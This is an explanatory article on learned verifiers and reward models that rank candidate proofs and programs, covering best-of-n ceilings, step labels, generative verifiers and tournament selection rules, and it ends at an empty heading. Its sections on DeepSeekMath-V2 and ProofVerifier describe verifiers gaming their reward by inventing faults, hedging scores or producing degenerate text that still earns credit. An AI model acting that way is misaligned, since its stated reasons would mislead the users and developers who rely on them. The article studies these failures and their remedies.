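# Learned verifiers and reward models for ranking candidate proofs and programs

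## Generating many candidates and picking one

A learned verifier is a model trained to judge whether a piece of work, such as a mathematical proof or a computer program, is correct. It is most often used to choose among many attempts at the same problem. A language model (the generator) writes the attempts, the verifier scores each one, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Developers also use these scores to train the generator, in which case the verifier is called a reward model.

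Selection can help because a language model builds its output by random sampling, so two requests for a proof of the same theorem usually yield different proofs, and one may be right where the other is wrong. Best-of-n means generating n complete attempts, called candidates, and returning the one that the scorer ranks highest. The use of a trained scorer goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which describes sampling 100 solutions to each school-level problem and returning the one the verifier ranked highest. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on training the Nemotron language models for olympiad mathematics, describes a similar final stage in which three models grade each finalist proof from 0 to 7. The proof with the highest mean over 48 such grades is submitted, and a tie goes to the shorter proof.

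### One problem, four candidates

Suppose the problem x is to prove that the sum of two odd integers is even. The generator writes four candidate proofs, c1 to c4, and the scorer V gives each a number between 0 and 1. The scores in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Argument | Correct? | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 3 + 5 = 8, 7 + 9 = 16 and 11 + 1 = 12, so the sum is always even. | No. Three examples leave all other cases open. | 0.08 |
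| c2 | Write both numbers as 2k + 1. Their sum is 4k + 2 = 2(2k + 1). | No. Using one k for both covers only two equal numbers. | 0.91 |
| c3 | Write the numbers as 2j + 1 and 2k + 1. Their sum is 2(j + k + 1). | Yes. | 0.88 |
| c4 | Two odd numbers cannot have an odd sum, so the sum is even. | No. It assumes the claim. | 0.15 |

The selection rule returns the candidate with the largest V(x, c). In their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) write this as the arg max of V over the pool. Here the rule returns c2, a wrong proof, by a margin of 0.03, although the pool contains a correct one.

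Only the order of scores within the pool matters, so adding 0.05 to every score would not change which candidate is picked. A scorer whose scores mean little in absolute terms can therefore still choose well, provided it separates good candidates from bad ones on the problem at hand. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four candidates of true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the 0.90 candidate, but if a judge ties all four at the top, the choice is random and the expected quality drops to about 0.74.

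*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also includes random tie-breaking in its definition of best-of-n, and points out that best-of-n returns only outputs the generator wrote. The procedure cannot, for example, repair c2 by giving it the second letter from c3.

### The ceiling on every selector

A perfect selector returns a correct candidate whenever the pool of n candidates contains one. Its success rate over a set of problems is oracle best-of-n. Papers on code call the same quantity pass@n, and others call it coverage.

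No real selector can beat oracle best-of-n, and Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) give a short proof in *LLM-as-an-Improver*. Let Y(c) be 1 if candidate c is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let H(x) be the largest Y in the pool for problem x, so that H(x) is 1 exactly when the pool contains a correct candidate. The selector returns a candidate from the pool, so that candidate's Y is at most H(x). Averaging over problems shows that the selector's accuracy is at most that of oracle best-of-n. The argument assumes nothing about the scorer or how the candidates relate to each other. If c3 were removed from the table above, for example, even a flawless verifier would return a wrong proof.

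Nobody knows H(x) while the system is running, because finding it requires grading every candidate. *ProofVerifier* (2026), which trains models to judge written proofs, tests selection on 18 competition problems with 48 candidate proofs each, and human graders had to mark all 864 proofs.

How high the ceiling sits depends on the generator. If each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the rest, then all n are wrong with probability (1 − p)^n, and so

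oracle best-of-n = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a weak generator with p = 0.05:

| n | Chance that all n are wrong | Oracle best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.599 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 0.077 | 92.3% |

A generator that fails 19 times in 20 would thus put a correct candidate into a pool of fifty about 12 times in 13. That pool holds only 2.5 correct candidates on average, though, and the scorer has to find one of them among 47 or so wrong ones. (The 5% is the base rate, the share of correct candidates before any selection, and it has a large effect on how far anyone should trust the pick.)

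Real candidates are not always independent. Some systems deliberately make them dependent by repairing an earlier attempt or showing the model its own failures. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) apply the formula to each problem separately and exclude such methods, because the formula holds only for independent draws with a fixed p.

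Even with independent draws, using an average p in the formula can give the wrong ceiling, because p varies between problems. Suppose p is 0.10 on half the problems in a collection and zero on the other half. The average is still 0.05, but ten candidates now give a ceiling of 33%, fifty give just under 50%, and no number of candidates can raise it above 50%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that putting the average p into the formula overstates the ceiling whenever difficulty varies.

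*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that on any single problem, the chance that all n draws fail shrinks by a constant factor with each draw. If a benchmark has enough very hard problems, the average of this chance across the benchmark falls only as a power of n. Halving the average then multiplies the number of draws by a fixed factor, whereas halving the chance on a single problem adds a fixed number of draws.

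*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), written about a mathematics competition for AI systems, assumes that one model with one prompt makes the same systematic errors whatever the random seed. The effective number of attempts is then N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to about 2.6 independent attempts. Giving each attempt a different strategy in its prompt did not fix the problem of shared errors.

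In apparent contrast, Bay and Yearick estimated that the correlation between attempts at a fixed problem is almost zero, about 0.0007. They used a public log of a small Llama model answering 500 competition problems 256 times each, in five separate runs, and based the estimate on how little each problem's success rate varied between runs.

One failure is evidence that a problem is hard for the model, which makes the next failure likelier, unless the model's success rate p on that problem is already known. The formula for the chance that at least one sample is correct is therefore sound for a single problem with its own p, but too optimistic for a whole benchmark with one average p. It also doesn't account for the difficulty of picking a correct answer when, for example, thirty of fifty samples give the same wrong one.

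Ranking can do no better than the best candidate in the pool, so improving on that requires adding candidates. Tomihari and Ichikawa feed the verifier's criticisms back to the generator, which writes up to three new candidates, and then they select again. Across two models and eight benchmarks, this beat selection from the original pool in nine of the sixteen combinations, by margins from 0.1 to about 4 percentage points.

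### Votes, tests, learned verifiers and formal checkers

Four kinds of judge do the selecting in this literature, and they differ in what they need to look at.

The method that takes the least compute is a vote among final answers, which returns the most common answer and needs no training. It fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong. In the log of 500 competition problems, a correct answer appeared among the 256 attempts for 88% of problems, but the vote returned it for 45%. Voting also doesn't work for proofs, because they have no final answer to count and two correct proofs of the same theorem almost never match word for word.

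A proof in ordinary language is an argument in sentences and formulas that should convince a competent reader that a statement must be true. It leaves out steps the reader can fill in, and deciding whether an omission is a gap takes judgement. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, recruited 13 judges with a background in olympiad competition to mark 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. When two judges marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time.

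Many mathematics problems do end in a number, and it is tempting to compare that number with an answer key and stop there. But a right answer can rest on a wrong argument. Cancel the two sixes in 16/64 and 1/4 comes out, which happens to be true. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, read 105 solutions to school word problems in which a small Llama model had reached the answer in the key, and found faulty reasoning in six. (Three more agreed with a key that was itself wrong.)

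On harder problems the loss can be much larger. Dekoninck and colleagues tested two 2025 models and found that OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30% of its final-answer accuracy when the proof also had to be correct, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8%. The difference suggests that a single correction factor would not work for every model.

Programs have no final answer either, but they can be tested on inputs whose correct outputs are known. Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list, and it starts from 0 and moves up whenever it meets a larger number. It returns 3 for the list 3, 1, 2 and 5 for the list 5, so it passes both tests. But for the list −4, −2 it returns 0 instead of −2. Passing tests shows only that the program is correct on the tested inputs. For this reason Tomihari and Ichikawa, who discard any new program that fails a public test, warn that the remaining programs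 can still fail the hidden tests.

Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the test suites of CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Some of these solutions failed on 35 of 122 problems, in part because some problems allowed several correct outputs and the tests accepted only one.

A learned verifier reads the candidate itself, so it can handle a proof without a final answer or a program without tests. It may be a model trained for grading or a general model prompted to grade. Either way, its verdict is a prediction, and it may accept a wrong proof that is confident and well written. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a proof by o3 for a problem from the 2022 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. One model judge, given reference material, identified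 that a key inequality in the proof fails for some values and awarded 1 point. A judge without that material called the proof "essentially correct" and awarded 7. Of the twenty largest disagreements of this kind, 80% involved polished proofs with fundamental logical errors.

Selection methods can fall far short of coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples per problem from 100 to 10,000 on a set of competition problems, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from voting or a general-purpose reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The experiment used 2024 tools, with a small generator and a reward model that had no special training in checking mathematics.

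A formal checker can determine whether a candidate proof is correct. In Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and writing their proofs as code, a proof has to break down into steps that each follow from fixed logical rules. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks every step and accepts or rejects the whole proof, regardless of whether a person or a language model wrote it. Other proof assistants work similarly. In *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (2026), a language model proposes short proof commands and the proof assistant Isabelle checks each one, so the guarantee of correctness comes entirely from Isabelle.

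With a checker like the Lean kernel, selection is trivial. The system returns any candidate the kernel accepts. This selection rule matches oracle best-of-n for the theorem as stated in Lean.

That statement is the specification. A specification sets out, in a formal language, the claim of a theorem or the behaviour a program must have. For the sum of two odd integers it can be one line:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : Int) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) : Even (a + b)
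```

Here a and b are integers, ha and hb are the assumptions that each is odd, and the claim follows the last colon. A valid proof cannot contain the mistake in c2, because the two assumptions supply separate numbers, j for a and k for b, and no rule allows a proof to treat them as equal without a reason.

The kernel checks the proof only against this line of code, so the line has to mean what its author intended. Someone specifying a sorting program might require the output to be in ascending order but forget to require that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and a formal checker will accept a proof that it does.

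## How a verifier learns to score a solution

Developers train a verifier on solutions labeled for correctness. The easiest way to label a solution is to compare its final answer with an answer key, and early training methods relied on this. As researchers learned which errors earlier verifiers missed, they changed the labels and, later, what the verifier has to write.

### Labels from final answers

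Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on about 7,500 school math word problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and marked each solution correct or wrong based only on its final number. Each training example is a triple (x, c, z), where x is the problem, c is the candidate solution, and z is 1 if the solution was marked correct and 0 if it was marked wrong. For example, if a problem asked how many rolls are left after a baker makes 4 trays of 6 and sells 9, any solution ending in 15 would get z = 1, even if its reasoning was wrong.

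| Solution c | Final answer | Outcome label z |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 9 = 15. | 15 | 1 |
| 4 + 6 = 10. 10 − 9 = 1. | 1 | 0 |
| 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 9 = 14. | 14 | 0 |
| 6 + 9 = 15. | 15 | 1 |

The verifier is a language model with one reserved entry in its vocabulary, and two extra trained parameters turn the model's raw value for that entry into the score V(x, c). Training pushes the score towards the label by minimising the squared error, averaged over all examples:

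loss = (V(x, c) − z)²

A wrong solution with a score of 0.9 adds 0.81 to this loss, and one with a score of 0.99 adds 0.98. Many later verifiers use the cross-entropy instead:

loss = −[z log V(x, c) + (1 − z) log(1 − V(x, c))]

Under cross-entropy, the same two scores give losses of 2.30 and 4.61. Squared error cannot exceed 1, while cross-entropy grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a wrong verdict. Cobbe and colleagues tried both losses and found a negligible difference.

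Cobbe and colleagues found two other choices that mattered. The first was to have the verifier make a prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word), always with the same target z, rather than once at the end of the solution. This task is noisier, since the early tokens rarely reveal how a solution will end, and training started more slowly. But the single-prediction verifier soon began to overfit, and the token-by-token version overtook it. They suspect that the extra predictions push the model to judge the reasoning along the way instead of memorising final answers. The second choice was to keep training the verifier to predict text, as an ordinary language model does, alongside the correctness task.

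With enough training problems, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier, but with few problems the verifier did not help. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suggest that the verifier may rely on fairly coarse cues rather than check the work thoroughly.

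All of the training solutions in this recipe come from one fixed generator. When developers later improve the generator, its mistakes change, and the verifier's training data has no examples of the new ones. Other methods of the period improved the generator in rounds by training it on its own correct solutions, but they discarded the incorrect ones.

In each of three rounds, *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) sampled 16 solutions per problem and labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer or, for programs, by whether it passed every test. The researchers added the correct solutions to the generator's training data and all the solutions to the verifier's. The generator improved each round, so the wrong solutions became harder to spot.

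They also replaced the single label with pairs. If 10 of a problem's 16 solutions are right and 6 are wrong, there are 60 ways to match a right one (y⁺) with a wrong one (y⁻). The training method, direct preference optimisation, compares the members of each pair:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with r(x, y) = β log [V(y | x) / G(y | x)]

The verifier is a language model, and V(y | x) is the probability it assigns to the text of solution y given problem x. G(y | x) is the same probability under a reference model trained only on the original data. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the verifier close to the reference model. The loss falls when the verifier raises the probability of the right solution relative to the wrong one. At test time, the system picks the solution with the highest V(y | x).

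Hosseini and colleagues report that V-STaR, tested with Llama 2 models, beat earlier methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. Part of the gain over methods without a verifier comes from extra computation, because V-STaR chose among 64 solutions while those methods returned one. The programming labels can also be wrong, because they come from tests, which can pass an incorrect program.

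In mathematics, the last row of the table shows the corresponding weakness. Adding 6 rolls to 9 rolls is the wrong way to count what is left, but it gives 15, the correct answer, so the solution is labeled correct in the training data.

How often a solution reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning depends on how easy the answer is to get by accident. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, examined yes/no questions that take several facts to answer, and that a coin flip would get right half the time. A small Llama 2 model gave the correct answer in 59% of its solutions, but GPT-4, given the relevant facts, judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of those, or about 11% of all solutions. On a sample of 100, GPT-4's judgements agreed only moderately well with the researchers' own (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement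 and 0 is chance).

The researchers then trained verifiers on positive examples of differing quality. The test offered five candidates for each question: one with a right answer and valid reasoning, two with a right answer and bad reasoning, and two that were wrong altogether. As the researchers replaced more of the ordinary positive examples with ones that GPT-4 had approved, the verifier picked the valid solution more often, but its rate of picking a right answer hardly changed. Someone who measured only final answers would have missed both the original defect and the improvement.

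Their remedy needs no human labels. The generator compares its own solutions that reach the correct answer, in pairs in a knockout tournament, and only the winner becomes a positive example. On the yes/no questions, this raised the rate of picking valid reasoning from 30% to 39%, but too many rounds of comparison amplified the model's bias toward longer text.

### Labels on each step

Another remedy is to have people mark the reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained a generator to write one step per line and hired labellers to mark each line as positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step is valid but doesn't make progress, or is slightly misleading. For the baker's problem, a labeller would mark both steps of the first solution positive. In the third solution, the labeller would mark the multiplication positive and the subtraction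 negative. The solution 6 + 9 = 15, which had an outcome label of 1, would be marked negative at its only step.

Labelling stopped at the first negative step. Later steps build on that mistake, so it is unclear what calling them correct would mean. Stopping there also keeps the effort comparable to marking a whole solution, because without an answer key a person has to find the first mistake anyway.

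The final dataset holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly eleven labels per solution. To join the project, labellers had to agree with the researchers' marks on at least 75% of 30 trial questions. Lightman and colleagues ranked each problem's solutions with their current best verifier and showed labellers the highest-scoring ones that ended in a wrong answer, because the verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a simulation with smaller models, selecting solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label from random sampling.

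The trained verifier gives each step a probability of being correct, and ranking requires a single number for the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities, while other work takes the lowest one. The two rules can disagree, as with these invented scores:

| Solution | Score of each step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 10 steps | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

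The product of the step scores ranks the short solution higher, although the verifier is more confident about every step of the long one. Using the product instead of the minimum made little difference in a test of 500 problems. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the verifier selected a correct one for 78.2% of the problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

In the main experiment by Lightman and colleagues, the step-trained verifier clearly beat the outcome-trained one, but the two had different training data. The outcome-trained verifier had about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, while the step labels mostly covered wrong solutions chosen for being convincing. The researchers therefore ran a second comparison, training small models on identical solutions, with the large step-trained verifier replacing the human labellers. The models trained on step labels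 did better at every dataset size. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, selecting solutions with the large step-trained verifier gave 72.9% accuracy, against 63.8% with the outcome-trained one and 61.3% with a majority vote.

Earlier work on school word problems had found no such gap in accuracy. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to the small number of step labels in that work. On their own curves, that few step labels would also give about the same accuracy as a large number of outcome labels.

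Labels were still expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) produced them without human labellers. It defines a good step as one from which the right answer is still reachable. To label a step, a second model, the completer, continues the solution from that point several times, and a program checks each final answer. The hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer, and the soft label is the fraction that do. If two of eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25.

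This definition measures whether a solution can still reach the correct answer, not whether the step is valid. In the baker's problem, a completer that starts from the false step "4 + 6 = 10" might still compute that 4 trays of 6 make 24 and go on to answer 15. One such recovery gives the false step a hard label of 1. If the completer recovers from a mistake one time in ten, the chance that the mistake is labeled 1 is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. The formula is the same as for oracle best-of-n, but here a higher number is worse.

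Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer agreed with theirs 86% of the time with four continuations per step, and less often with more. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew, but a verifier trained on soft labels did no better than one trained on hard labels.

With three generators of 34 to 70 billion parameters, verifiers trained on these labels beat outcome-trained ones by around one point on school problems and by 1.7 to 4.1 points on harder competition problems. With a 7-billion-parameter generator and verifier, the gain on competition problems was only 0.9 points, and it became a loss of 0.2 points after reinforcement learning improved the generator. The automatic labels also produced a better verifier than OpenAI's human labels. This is weak evidence that machine labels are better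 than human ones, because the human labels covered text by GPT-4 rather than by the Llama models being tested, and the automatic dataset was four times larger.

Labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step takes about 80 further generations. The method also requires an answer to check against, so it cannot label the steps of a proof.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes later step-level verifiers, some trained on labels from formal verification tools instead of people, and others built for software agents, where the value of a single action often becomes clear only from the eventual outcome. It also argues that step-level verifiers are still learned models, as opaque as outcome-trained ones and as open to generators exploiting their errors.

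### Verifiers that write out their reasons

The verifiers described so far return numbers without reasons, and they have no room to redo a calculation or try a counterexample before reaching a verdict. A generative verifier writes an analysis of the solution and then a verdict, generating text one token at a time like any language model. The subtitle of *Generative Verifiers* (2024) calls this "reward modeling as next-token prediction". *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) says generative verifiers are popular because they draw on everything a language model can already do in text and because their verdicts come with a justification.

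A verifier that gives written reasons can still be unreliable. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on step-level verifiers, points out that generative verifiers and those that output only a number both learn from imperfect labels and can have systematic biases.

Training a generative verifier also raises the new question of what counts as a good analysis. Most recent systems train by reinforcement learning. The model writes many analyses, a rule gives each a reward, and training makes the high-reward outputs more likely. If the rule scores only the verdict, the content of the analysis does not affect the reward.

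### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the invented fault

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that the Chinese company DeepSeek ran into while building a model for written proofs. By then, models trained on final answers had come close to perfect scores in answer-only mathematics competitions, but they still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted invalid proofs as correct.

DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, had one of its models write and repeatedly revise proofs, and gave a random sample to mathematical experts. The experts scored each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic was sound overall but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. Citing a theorem from a paper without proving it also ruled out a 1. The verifier receives the problem, the proof and these criteria, and writes an analysis followed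 by its own score s′. Where s is the expert's score, the reward was at first

R = R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

The format reward is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. The score reward is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a miss by one level, and 0 for a miss by two levels.

This rule does not check the faults named in the analysis. A verifier can earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score and citing a fault that does not exist. For example, it could learn that proofs that look a certain way tend to get low scores, and attach any plausible complaint. A user who relied on such an analysis to repair the proof would try to fix the wrong thing.

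The rule can also give a higher average reward for answering 0.5 when the verifier is uncertain, so a score of 0.5 doesn't always indicate a minor error. Suppose that experts gave proofs of some kind a 0 in 45% of cases, a 0.5 in 10% and a 1 in 45%, and that the verifier cannot tell them apart. Always answering 0 or always answering 1 earns 0.50 on average, while always answering 0.5 earns 0.55.

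DeepSeek's repair was a second judge, the meta-verifier, which reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis. It assesses whether the faults in the analysis exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of analyses 0, 0.5 or 1 for quality, and DeepSeek trained the meta-verifier to predict those grades in the same way it had trained the verifier. The verifier's reward then became a product:

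R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The faulty proof c2 from earlier uses the same k for both odd numbers. Suppose its expert score is 0 and the format is correct. The meta-verifier's grades in this example are invented.

| Fault named in the analysis | s′ | R_score | R_meta | Reward without meta-verifier | Reward with meta-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4k + 2 = 2(2k + 1) is an arithmetic mistake" (it is not) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
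| One k for both numbers covers only equal numbers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One k for both numbers, a minor slip in notation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the invented arithmetic mistake earns as much as the correct diagnosis, but under the product it earns nothing. The third row also earns less under the product, because leaving out almost all cases is a more serious flaw than a notation problem.

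After this change, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. By this measure, the meta-verifier made the verifier's stated reasons more trustworthy but didn't make it any better at telling good proofs from bad ones. The meta-verifier that rated these analyses had also supplied the reward during training, so some of the rise could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, even if they are no better.

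The meta-verifier also made it possible to label new proofs without experts. As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and took people longer to find. Shao and colleagues observed that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one from scratch, and built the following procedure on it:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model writes m assessments of whether the fault is real. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
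3. The procedure then looks at the analyses with the lowest score. If at least k of these are valid, the proof gets that lowest score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid fault, the label is 1. In any remaining case, the proof goes to an expert or into the bin.

Running many analyses gives the verifier more chances to catch an error. If a single analysis finds a certain fault 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of eight finds it 94% of the time. But the attempts may not be independent. If the verifier never detects a certain type of error, running more analyses won't help, and the procedure will label the faulty proof 1 and train the verifier on it as an example of a correct proof.

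DeepSeek replaced human annotation with this procedure in its last two rounds of training. The paper reports that the automatic labels agree well with expert judgement but gives no agreement rate in its main text, so it is hard to tell how many faulty proofs the procedure accepted. The resulting model, which both writes and checks proofs, reached gold-medal level on olympiad problems.

### Paying mostly for the error

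MiniMax's *MaxProof*, a 2026 account of how another Chinese company trained its M3 model on proofs, starts from the same worry. If a verifier only has to choose one of four verdicts (no errors, minor gaps, errors, fundamentally wrong), it may learn to guess from surface patterns without reading the proof closely. MiniMax therefore trained a separate model, the Verifier Expert, to analyse the key steps, list the errors and then give a verdict. Its reward is a weighted sum:

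R = 0.7 × R_error + 0.3 × R_verdict

R_error measures how well the listed errors match a reference list in meaning, and R_verdict measures whether the verdict matches the reference verdict. For the proof c2, inventing an arithmetic mistake but giving the right verdict would score 0.3, whereas DeepSeek's product gives 0. Naming the real error but giving the wrong verdict would score 0.7. The sum is more forgiving than the product in both cases, and it gives some reward to a model that only guesses verdicts.

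The two systems also check the verifier's reported faults differently. DeepSeek's meta-verifier judges whether each fault is real, so the verifier can earn the reward for a fault that no expert had written down. MiniMax compares each fault with a fixed list, which is more predictable but gives no credit for a real fault missing from the list.

MiniMax's reference answers come from models rather than people. In an earlier stage, when MiniMax trained its proof-writing model, several judges built on other developers' leading models scored each candidate proof, and the lowest score became final. The Verifier Expert learns to reproduce that final judgement, including its list of errors. MiniMax chose the lowest score because rewarding wrong proofs had derailed its previous training effort, so it was willing to reject more correct proofs in order to pass fewer wrong ones. A verifier trained on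 these labels learns the strict standard, along with any error that all the judges share. MiniMax also balanced the four verdicts in the training data, because "no errors" and "errors" together made up about 65% of the original judgements.

### Many kinds of proof and unanimous judges

*ProofVerifier* focuses on the training data and keeps the reward simple. A verifier trained on only one kind of proof may learn the features of that kind instead of what makes a proof valid. The dataset therefore varies the source of the problem, the model that wrote the proof and the prompting method. It contains 20,904 proofs, each with a problem and a verdict. Some prompts asked for a proof from scratch and others for a rewrite of a reference proof. A third method hid key steps of a reference proof and had a model fill them in, which produces errors that resemble human ones and are harder to spot.

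DeepSeek-R1 judged each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged it once each. The team kept a proof only if all five judgements agreed. People then checked a small sample from each combination of source, prompt and model, and the team discarded the whole combination if the human and machine verdicts differed too often.

Twelve of the 30 combinations failed this check, so unanimity among the models was not enough on its own. In the combinations that passed, the machine labels agreed with people 94.3% of the time on average, so roughly one in 17 could be wrong. The audit took less than 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours to label everything by hand. Requiring unanimity probably also removes many of the proofs that are hardest to judge, which are the ones a verifier could learn the most from.

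The reward depends only on whether the final verdict is right, so a verifier that invents a fault still gets full reward if its verdict is correct, as it did under DeepSeek's first rule. With two possible verdicts, even a random guess is right half the time. During training, the verifiers began to produce loops, repeated phrases and abrupt conclusions, and training reinforced these outputs when they happened to end in the right verdict. The team added another language model to catch such outputs and cancel their reward, and it flagged between 0.6% and 2% of outputs in one stretch of training. This model checks whether the text is coherent but not whether the mathematics is correct, so a fluent analysis with an imaginary fault passes.

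Output length was another source of instability. A verifier can accept a proof in a few lines, but rejecting one takes longer because it has to locate the flaw. Giving each output the same total weight in training led to short, careless acceptances, while giving each token the same weight led to long, repetitive text. A blend of 60% per-output and 40% per-token weighting kept the length stable.

On 238 human-labelled proofs, the resulting 8-billion-parameter verifier judged 76.8% correctly, up from 71.6% for the model it started from. The 32-billion-parameter version reached 82.4%, higher than GPT-5-mini (74.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (74.5%), two of the models that supplied its training labels. It could surpass them because it learned from verdicts on which all the judges agreed, which are more reliable than any single judge's. On the human-marked proofs of the Open Proof Corpus, however,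 it scored 81.3%, slightly below Gemini's 82.7%.

The team also tested the value of variety by removing one kind at a time. With only one way of prompting, the 8-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy fell to 69.9%, below its starting accuracy. That version also had only a third of the data, which may explain some of the drop.

A cleaner comparison is with a verifier that Dekoninck and colleagues had trained from the same starting model on about 3,000 proofs from their corpus. It scored 82.0% on proofs from that corpus but 64.6% on the ProofVerifier test set, worse than the starting model. ProofVerifier's own 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.7% on the corpus proofs and 76.8% on the ProofVerifier test set.

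## From scores to a chosen proof

A generative verifier samples its analysis, just as the generator samples its proofs, so two runs on the same proof can end in different verdicts. A single verdict is also coarse. A verifier that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" may accept five of sixteen candidates, and the system still has to return one. The rules in use for choosing a proof from these verdicts differ in compute by a factor of thirty or more.

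### The rules and their costs

The simplest rule judges each proof once and returns the one with the highest score. For 16 proofs, this takes 16 calls (runs of the judging model). Ties are common with yes-or-no verdicts, and the rule then picks at random among the accepted proofs.

Repeating each judgment and averaging the results breaks most ties. Suppose the verifier accepts the faulty proof c2 from earlier, which uses the same k for two odd numbers, in 40% of runs and the correct proof c3 in 90%. After one judgment of each, c3 is ahead 54% of the time and tied 42% of the time, so a system that breaks ties with a coin flip returns c3 75% of the time. After 32 judgments of each, c3 is ahead practically every time. Judging 16 proofs 32 times each takes 16 × 32 = 512 verifier calls.

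Averaging removes only the random part of the verifier's error, so a slip that the verifier habitually overlooks survives any number of judgments.

Under a third rule, the generator writes proofs one at a time, and the system stops at the first one the verifier accepts. This saves compute on easy problems and allows the system to give up and return nothing. But it needs a threshold for acceptance, so the absolute level of the scores matters as well as their order. With a threshold of 0.5 on the four example proofs, the system rejects c1 (0.08), accepts c2 (0.91) and stops before it reaches the correct proof.

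The judging model can also compare two proofs and choose the better one. In a knockout tournament, it compares 16 proofs in pairs, then compares the winners in pairs, and so on until one is left. Each comparison eliminates one proof, so the knockout takes 15 comparisons. A round-robin tournament compares every pair, which takes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 comparisons, and returns the proof with the most wins.

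The knockout is cheap because it never gives a proof a second chance. Suppose only one of the 16 proofs is correct and the judging model prefers it to any wrong proof 90% of the time. The correct proof has to win four comparisons in a row, which happens 66% of the time. With all pairs compared, it wins 13.5 of its 15 comparisons on average, and an ordinary wrong proof wins about seven, so one or two lost comparisons seldom matter. (A wrong proof that is unusually persuasive would also beat the other wrong ones, and then the contest is closer.)

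One compromise between the two is the pivot tournament, which Tomihari and Ichikawa use as a baseline. It arranges the proofs in a random ring, compares each with its neighbors, and makes the k best performers "pivots". It then compares every proof only with the pivots. For N proofs this takes N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, or 45 for 16 proofs and two pivots.

| Rule | Calls for 16 proofs | Calls for 256 proofs |
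|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 15 | 255 |
| One judgment each | 16 | 256 |
| Pivot tournament, two pivots | 45 | 765 |
| All pairs compared | 120 | 32,640 |
| 32 judgments each | 512 | 8,192 |

Comparing two proofs takes more compute than judging one, because the model has to read both. Judgments can all run at the same time, but each round of a knockout tournament can't start until the previous one finishes. A tournament also always produces a winner, even from sixteen wrong proofs, so the result doesn't indicate whether the winner is correct.

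### Judging against comparing

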